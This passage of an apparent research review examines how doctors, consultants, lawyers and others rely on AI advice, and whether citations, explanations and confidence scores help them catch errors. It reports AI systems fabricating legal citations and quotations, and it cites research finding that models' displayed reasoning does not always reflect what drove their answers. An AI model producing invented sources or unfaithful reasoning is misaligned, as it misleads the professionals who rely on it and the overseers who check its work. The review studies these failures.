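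More than two thirds of the apparent over-reliance therefore matches what doctors did without the advice. A study that recorded only the 55.8% would have greatly overstated the assistant's influence. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but with 13 doctors the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 38.8% also suggests that the same features of the case led both the model and the doctors to the wrong answer. If so, the model's agreement would reassure a doctor when she most needed a different opinion.

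### An exercise with medical students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank the possible diagnoses for one case, consult a chatbot, and rank them again. All had first attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for the other 94.

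Students whose accuracy improved or worsened reported more influence from the chatbot than students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

No group ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, so some of the changes in ranking might have come from taking a second look. The students who did worst at first improved the most. Some of this would happen without any help, because some low first scores are due to bad luck and the highest scorers have little room to improve.

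A randomised trial supports the idea that novices can gain a great deal from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for students without one. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of those without. Almost none of the students with a model would have diagnosed that case correctly on their own, so they had almost no correct answers to abandon.

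### From better decisions to healthier patients

Physicians in these studies diagnosed written or computer-based cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, reports a trial with real patients. In 16 Kenyan clinics, 103 clinical officers (health workers who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors) saw 9,691 patients. Half of the officers used AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o checked their electronic notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026).

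Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The researchers conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Failure was so rare that a lot of uncertainty remains even with nearly 10,000 patients in the trial.

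The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the officers' notes and recommendations improved. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Many common illnesses get better within two weeks whatever the treatment, so a tool could correct real mistakes without visibly changing outcomes over that period. For the same reason, if AI Consult led some officers to abandon correct decisions, most of their patients would probably have recovered too.

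### Consultants, lawyers and programmers

The largest experiment outside medicine found both gains and losses among management consultants using the same model. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. One set of tasks involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher in quality. Those who had scored in the bottom half on a preliminary task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those in the top half.

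The researchers had designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong on its own, without a planted error. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet that suggested one conclusion and interview notes that showed why it was mistaken. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it. Unlike the Lahore trial, this experiment had a group without AI, so it shows that people did worse with AI than they would have done alone. Consultants who had received a short introduction to prompting did no better than those who hadn't, and if anything did worse.

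In law, the best randomised evidence comes from students near the end of their degrees. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 of them realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter. The students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or without AI. Both tools made them considerably more productive, and o1-preview also deepened their legal analysis. However, o1-preview introduced some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. A lawyer supervising someone who used o1-preview would have to check for a few false citations in a memo that was otherwise better than usual.

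Programmers can test advice by running it, which should protect them from bad suggestions, but testing takes time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The developers' mistaken impression of their own speed is a more lasting warning, because most organisations judge these tools by asking the people who use them.

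### Do expert and model together beat the better of the two?

An expert can do better work with a model than without one and still do worse than the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content. Most of the systems tested were not language models, so the average may not hold for current tools.

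The later medical trials nonetheless fit the pattern for a stronger AI, since physicians who worked with the AI scored lower than the AI alone. In Qazi's earlier trial, physicians with GPT-4o scored 11.5 points below GPT-4o alone. On the nephrology test, GPT-5 alone was right on 77.1% of the questions, while physicians who had its help were right on 57.5%. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite figures from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians scored 82% and 85% in two ways of working with AI, and the AI alone scored 90%.

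The adoption and resistance rates explain how this happens. Compared with simply accepting every answer, an expert gains the cases in which she rightly overrules the model and loses those in which she wrongly overrules it:

pair's accuracy − model's accuracy = resistance rate × share of cases where only the expert is right − (1 − adoption rate) × share of cases where only the model is right

This assumes, as before, that nothing changes when the professional and the AI are both right or both wrong. In the nephrology trial, physicians wrongly overruled GPT-5 in 93 cases, while their initial answers were right in only 69. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69, keeping 68 of those answers would not have made up for the 93 errors. To match GPT-5, the physicians would have needed to accept its corrections far more often or be right much more often where it was wrong.

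This doesn't mean hospitals should use the model alone, because a person had already selected and summarised the facts in these cases, and each had a single official answer. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons. They won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

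### The studies compared

The figures below measure different things, so a larger number doesn't always mean a larger effect. Gains measured with a model's ordinary advice already include any losses from its wrong answers.

| Study | Design | Participants | Model | Gain with correct or ordinary advice | Loss with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial with planted errors | Randomised; errors in 3 of 6 cases for one group | 44 AI-trained physicians | GPT-4o | No group without AI | 14.0 points, compared with error-free advice |
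| Dratsch and colleagues | Each reader saw right and wrong suggestions | 27 radiologists | Simulated classifier | No group without AI | From about 80% correct to 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Goh and colleagues | Randomised; ordinary advice | 50 physicians | GPT-4 | 2 points, not significant | Not measured |
| *Management Reasoning* | Randomised; ordinary advice | 92 physicians | GPT-4 | 6.5 points | Not measured |
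| Earlier Lahore trial | Randomised; ordinary advice | 58 AI-trained physicians | GPT-4o | 27.5 points | Not measured |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Randomised; AI group answered before and after advice | 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists | GPT-5 | 20 points; 48% of correctable errors corrected | 1 of 69 correct answers |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answers before and after advice | 46 physicians | A language model | About 64% of correctable errors corrected | About 36% of correct answers that the model contradicted |
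| Cusacovich and colleagues | Randomised by case; simulated consultations | 13 family doctors | System built on GPT-4o | 12.3 points | 17 points more agreement with wrong suggestions, not significant |
| Hayden and colleagues | Before and after; no comparison group | 185 medical students | Chatbot | 65 students improved | 26 students worsened |
| Kenyan clinic trial | Randomised by clinical officer; real patients | 103 clinical officers | GPT-4o | No significant change in treatment failure | Not measured |
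| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Randomised; one task chosen to mislead the model | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | Quality about 40% higher on suitable tasks | About 19 points fewer correct answers |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Randomised; ordinary advice | 127 law students | o1-preview and Vincent AI | Higher productivity with both tools | Some invented material with o1-preview |
| Becker and colleagues | Randomised by task; ordinary advice | 16 software developers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | None; tasks took 19% longer | Not measured separately |

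## Do citations, explanations and confidence signals help experts catch errors?

Many AI tools show links to sources, an explanation or a confidence score beside the answer to help the reader judge it. These can help an expert spot a mistake, but they can also make a mistake more convincing. A good signal makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice when it is right, but not when it is wrong.

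### How a model produces a cited answer

On its own, a model answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system first finds documents and adds them to the prompt. Chanda and colleagues built such a system for dermatology, called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant). They divided clinical guidelines and a textbook into short passages, then converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. CORA finds the 50 passages closest to a question, and a controlling model checks whether they contain enough information. If they don't, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to twice. Another program then ranks the results, and the answering model receives the best ten passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to list the ones it used.

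Retrieval can make answers more accurate as well as supply references. On questions drawn from recent case reports, which the models could not have seen in training, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%.

But a search for passages that resemble the question may miss the fact that decides the answer. The model can also misread a passage, or answer from its training and cite a passage on the same subject. Suppose the doctor with the sodium patient had used a system like this. Her question about thiazides would probably have retrieved a genuine guideline stating that they often cause low sodium. The guideline would be relevant and correct, but it wouldn't show that the thiazide caused this patient's low sodium. Looking it up would only reassure her, although the same check would expose a fabricated reference.

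The number of citations is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models instructed to cite their sources. They did so in 85% to 98% of responses, but a model's citation rate did not track its accuracy. In *Search Arena* (2025), people preferred answers with more citations, including citations that were irrelevant to the claim beside them.

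### What physicians did with CORA's citations

Chanda and colleagues tested CORA with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own. For this part of the study, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model a clinic could run on its own computers.

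Across 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

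The adoption and resistance rates were both about 64% overall, but both varied sharply depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

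When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases and kept it in the other 8 (34.8%). With so few cases, that rate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%, and if three more physicians had kept their answers, it would have been close to half. The gap between 92.0% and 34.8% is too large to be explained by chance alone, but its true size could be quite different.

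It is also unclear how much of the gap the citations caused. Chanda and colleagues recorded whether each physician thought a passage supported CORA's answer, but did not randomly assign supporting and non-supporting passages. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own answer might have read an ambiguous passage as support for CORA. In that case, her change of mind came before the rating. Physicians may also have been less sure of their own answers on the questions where a misleading passage looked convincing. They showed only low to moderate agreement about individual citations, so the ratings reflect the reader as well as the passage.

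Physicians lost 23 correct answers in all, but the table accounts for only 17 (2 + 15). Chanda and colleagues don't comment on the difference. The resistance rate covers only the 48 decisions where CORA contradicted a correct answer, so the other six losses must be cases where a physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared. These physicians may have clicked on the wrong option, or found the citations so unconvincing that they changed their minds, but the published counts don't show which.

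It was reasonable to trust a citation that seemed to support CORA's answer. Among the disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support it and 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Switching to CORA's answer whenever a citation seemed to support it would have corrected far more errors than it introduced. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it.

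Such a rule doesn't protect against misleading citations, which were common among CORA's errors. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA got about 24 of these wrong. On about 11 of the 24, at least two physicians thought that a citation supported the wrong answer.

The study required physicians to read every cited passage, which many would not do at work. It also highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources, so physicians could not give a famous textbook extra weight. It used only questions for which CORA had rated its evidence as sufficient, less than half of the full set. In ordinary use, a system would also receive questions that its documents don't cover.

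### When the sources contradict the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, randomised whether people saw sources. They gave 308 members of the public hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictitious model. Half were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources.

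When answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, as a good signal should. The researchers had found the links real, relevant and generally accurate, so readers who opened one could often spot a wrong answer. With CORA, most physicians who gave up a correct answer had read a passage that seemed to support the wrong one.

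Most participants (189 of 308) didn't click on any links. When the model was wrong, those who clicked still got most questions wrong, but they did better than those who had links and didn't click (37.0% correct, compared with 24.2%). Clicking takes effort, so careful people may have clicked more, which may explain part of the difference.

### Explanations and wrong answers

In the same experiment, when answers had no links, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained an obvious contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. In one contradictory case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve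 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned them, so other features of those questions may have mattered too.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for readers who have no other way to check an answer. The participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of about 25. They judged eight answers to difficult Indian engineering entrance questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

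In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 members of the public eight claims each, with a model's true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. The experiment is also part of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that found only a moderate correlation between trust and reliance.

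The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers in all three experiments.

| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| | Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| | Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
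| | Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | Certainty score only | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| | Explanation of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 |
| | Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 |

The levels are not comparable across experiments because the questions differed and only the fact-checkers could ask for more research. The differences within each experiment are more informative.

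Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures only weakly support this. People who saw a trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted many more right ones. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than four points.

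The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers attribute that to the participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited every group in the same way. The group that saw arguments for and against did best, with 40.9% false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The result is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

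In the fact-checking experiment, neither type of explanation made a statistically significant difference to how often people used the model's verdicts. However, participants who had an explanation opened all the evidence 55–57% of the time, compared with 83% for those who saw only the certainty score. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the documents. This did them no clear harm here, but it could in a task where the explanation is more persuasive or the evidence is harder to read.

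People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%).

### An explanation helps if it makes the answer easier to check

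Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the system reached that answer.

In their main example, a system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can trace it in seconds, accept it if it works, and spend her effort on the mazes where it doesn't. She and the system can then do better together than either would alone, even if the system makes more mistakes than she does.

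Highlighting the words that led a system to call a film review positive doesn't help in the same way. Those words may be positive while the rest of the review is damning. The reader learns something about the system's method but still has to read the review. On this view, most explanations fail because they give plausible reasons for a conclusion but no quick way to test it.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing the answer with a confidence score worked as well as adding the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, and someone who didn't know the results might have sorted a few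 of the tasks differently.

Later experiments mostly fit the argument. Links to accurate sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, while explanations without links did not. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate to readers and incorrect claims seem less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not decisions based on them.

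CORA is the hardest case for the theory. Physicians had the source text, were trained to understand it and had to read it before deciding. Yet they were less likely to resist a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it. Fok and Weld could rightly reply that a passage on the right subject doesn't verify an answer unless it settles the question, but physicians have to recognise the difference themselves. In 23 of the 48 cases where only the physician was right, the physician thought that a passage supported the wrong answer. An explanation can therefore make an answer seem verified even when it doesn't help the reader check it.

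A variation on the maze helps explain why this happens. Suppose there are three exits and someone needs to find the closest. If the system draws a path to one exit, she can confirm that the path works, but she still doesn't know whether another is shorter. Fok and Weld predict that she would need to see the shortest path to all three. Multiple-choice medical questions also require finding the best answer, as does most diagnosis. A passage that fits one skin disease may fit another equally well. The doctor with the sodium patient would have needed sources on both the antidepressant and the thiazide, and the date each drug was started. Arguments for and against an answer help more with this kind of comparison than a one-sided argument does, which may be why they did best in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

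Fok and Weld also question whether every acceptance of wrong advice should count as over-reliance. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system on the rare occasion when it is wrong, this is over-reliance under the usual definition, although she made the sensible choice. They propose judging her strategy by whether she followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what she knew. By that standard, many of the 15 physicians' decisions to give up a correct answer for a cited one were reasonable. The patient would still receive the wrong diagnosis, so a hospital needs to know both how sensible its doctors' strategy is and how often it fails.

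### Confidence in words and numbers

At best, a confidence signal helps readers decide which answers to check and when to prefer their own judgement, but it doesn't help them verify an answer.

To help experts catch errors, a confidence score has to be well calibrated. If a model is right in 85 of the 100 answers it marks as 85% certain, a doctor should usually follow it if she would get 70% of those questions right on her own, but not if she would get 95% right. She still can't tell from the score which 15 answers are wrong. The score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 85% of the time could attach 85% to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its score would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

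A developer can take a confidence score from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. Steyvers and colleagues found useful information in the probabilities. Palod and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others in which models' stated confidence was often too high, particularly on tasks that need specialised knowledge, as experts' questions do.

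Readers respond to confidence scores even when the scores are uninformative. In the fact-checking experiment, people used the model's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The researchers had made high and low certainty equally common among right and wrong verdicts, so following the score could not help people tell which verdicts were right.

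The same experiment shows how hard a percentage can be to interpret. One verdict read "False", with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated this score from how evenly the model spread its probability across possible outputs, which a reader would be unlikely to guess. A reader who took it as the chance that the verdict was right would have reason to prefer "True". Some participants who saw a written explanation of the uncertainty found it contradictory and confusing.

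Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found similar confusion when they interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

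The team then showed each of 5,151 American adults one right or wrong chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people also saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording such as "Plant experts agree". On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence signal as slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence one (3.77 compared with 3.62). The signal had much the same effect on right and wrong answers, and no format had a clearly larger effect than the others. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

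A warning can also lead readers to reject good advice. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. The best result so far is still from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's own probabilities.

Most of this evidence comes from lay people, and the large experiment measured impressions rather than decisions. Experts might make better use of a well-calibrated confidence score, because they have some idea of how often they are right themselves. All these signals came from a single model, whereas some researchers build traffic-light warnings by comparing several models.

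### Does the displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Explanations do not reliably help experts catch errors. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. An explanation can be one without the other. Palod and colleagues cite several studies on this point, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' written reasoning does not always match what drove their answers. Other work they cite found that correct reasoning was only loosely connected to correct answers. Users of the leading commercial models usually can't see the full reasoning, because the developers show what appears to be a summary.

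Readers can't identify faithful reasoning by how it looks. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the reasoning traces. DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers, wrote one-sided arguments afterwards. In 83.0% of cases, participants rated the arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces.

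Kim and colleagues produced their explanations similarly, by asking a model why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. These explanations resembled the ones the model gave when simply asked the question. An expert who asks a model to justify its answer may therefore get an argument for it that was written after the fact.

Fok and Weld point out that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it lets the reader verify the answer. A lawyer working on one case can check whether each step of a legal argument follows and whether the cited statute applies, even if the model reached its conclusion another way. But she can't infer from a sound argument that the model will reason soundly about her next case.

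## What goes wrong when the expert cannot check the claim?

Sources and explanations help an expert when they let her test the answer. Some claims she can't check even with sources and explanations, so she has to judge how reliable the AI is instead. Experts also sometimes assume they can't check a claim when doing so would take two minutes.

### Why a claim may be out of reach

An expert may be unable to check a claim because its source is missing or closed. Suppose an economist asks what a paywalled industry report forecasts for steel demand, and the model gives her a figure. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, list ways such an answer can mislead. The model may cite a page that only repeats the original, attribute invented content to a real source, or invent the source. The typical failure is that she cites the report for a number she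 has never seen in it, and her readers take the citation as confirmation.

A summary creates a similar problem even when the expert has the source. Every sentence in a summary of a patient's record can be true while the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. A doctor who checks each sentence against the record will find no errors. To find the omission, she has to read the record itself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Models also drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that three widely used models stated conclusions more broadly than the original papers did in 26% to 73% of summaries.

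When a question falls outside an expert's own field, the typical mistake is to check only the parts of the answer they know how to check. For example, a contracts lawyer who asks an AI about the tax treatment of a pension can open the tax statute and confirm that the cited section exists and is quoted correctly, but she may not know that another section overrides it.

A third obstacle is time. An emergency doctor with one minute to choose a drug can't spend an hour reading about a rare interaction. She will probably skip the check or look up only what is quick to find, such as the normal dose.

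No source can confirm a claim about the future, such as whether a regulator will approve a merger next year. An adviser can verify every fact behind the forecast and then mistakenly trust the forecast as much as the facts. Intelligence analysts face this problem constantly, and often never learn whether they were right.

Finally, the expert's skill may have faded. A radiologist who has spent years reading scans with an AI system marking the suspicious areas may no longer notice what the system misses. Because she still looks at every scan, she may not realise that she can no longer check some of the system's claims.

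In several of these examples, the expert does check the answer, but in a way that could not have found the error. For this reason, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. In their review, nearly all studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it.

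### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check would find the error, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model's load calculation is seriously wrong. Recalculating it would catch an error 80% of the time, and building on a wrong figure would waste 100 hours. The check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 hours of her time. If she is working outside her field and would catch only 1% of errors, the same check is worth at most three minutes.

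When d is near zero, more effort on the same check is wasted, however much is at stake. The expert can find another source, such as a colleague in the right field, which is a different check with a higher d. She can limit the stakes, for example by testing a change on one machine before changing the whole line. Or she can decline to act on the claim. A doctor with a sick patient can't always do that, because not treating the patient is also a decision.

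The rule is only as reliable as its inputs. The expert has to guess p, and a long, fluent answer tends to make her guess too low. She may also count only her own share of L. In a New York trademark case described below, a lawyer's unchecked citations led the court to enter judgment against his client.

The value of d also depends on the kind of error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sets out which checks catch which mistakes in legal work. A free lookup tool shows whether a cited case exists. Finding out whether the case supports the point takes a careful reading, and finding out whether a later court has overturned it takes a citator (a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions). Spotting a needless concession in the argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. A brief could therefore pass the lookup even if it misstates every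 case it cites.

### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings have produced the best-documented failures of checking. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected court decisions about AI-fabricated material. His list had about 712 cases in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and to 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reported in November that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.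 In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

These totals show that the problem has grown, but they don't give an error rate. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court dealt with false citations, so he misses those that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from judges who now look for invented cases.

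The errors have also become harder to spot. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases. In that case, a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 over a reply brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. One passage said that an earlier court had reversed a sanction that it had actually upheld. The lawyer blamed publicly available case summaries. The judges searched for summaries containing the quotations, found none, and concluded that she had taken no steps to verify her factual claims.

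These lawyers had the sources and the training to check all of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a model's citations are false, a lookup catches 95% of those, and each false citation that gets through takes up 40 hours of the lawyer's time. Each lookup then saves about 23 minutes on average and takes about two. Reading the passage behind each quotation takes longer, but would still be worth it at these stakes. The explanation must therefore lie in what the lawyers did instead of checking.

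### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as looking for work. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that it contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

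The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Rudge noticed the problem because of a book attributed to a Sydney law professor. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside the professor's field. A reader without that knowledge would have seen an ordinary reference. The report had been public for weeks before Rudge raised the alarm.

Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a system based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not answer the news agency's question about whether AI had generated the errors. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

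That may be true, but it doesn't help a reader who relied on the references to judge the findings. If recommendations stay the same after their sources are removed, either other evidence supported them or the sources were included for appearance, and someone outside the project can't easily tell which. The department could have checked all 141 references in about 12 hours, at five minutes each, but it presumably expected a firm of Deloitte's standing to have done so.

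### The mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released

A specialist may need months to check a long mathematical proof, and few people may be able to do it, even though a proof should be the easiest kind of claim to check because everything a reader needs is in principle on the page. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), describing the correctness of its model's earlier research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review."

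On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these issues in an internal audit, and that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification.

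Some of the proofs have a much stronger check because they are also written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can test every step. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the prose version is. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version in October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

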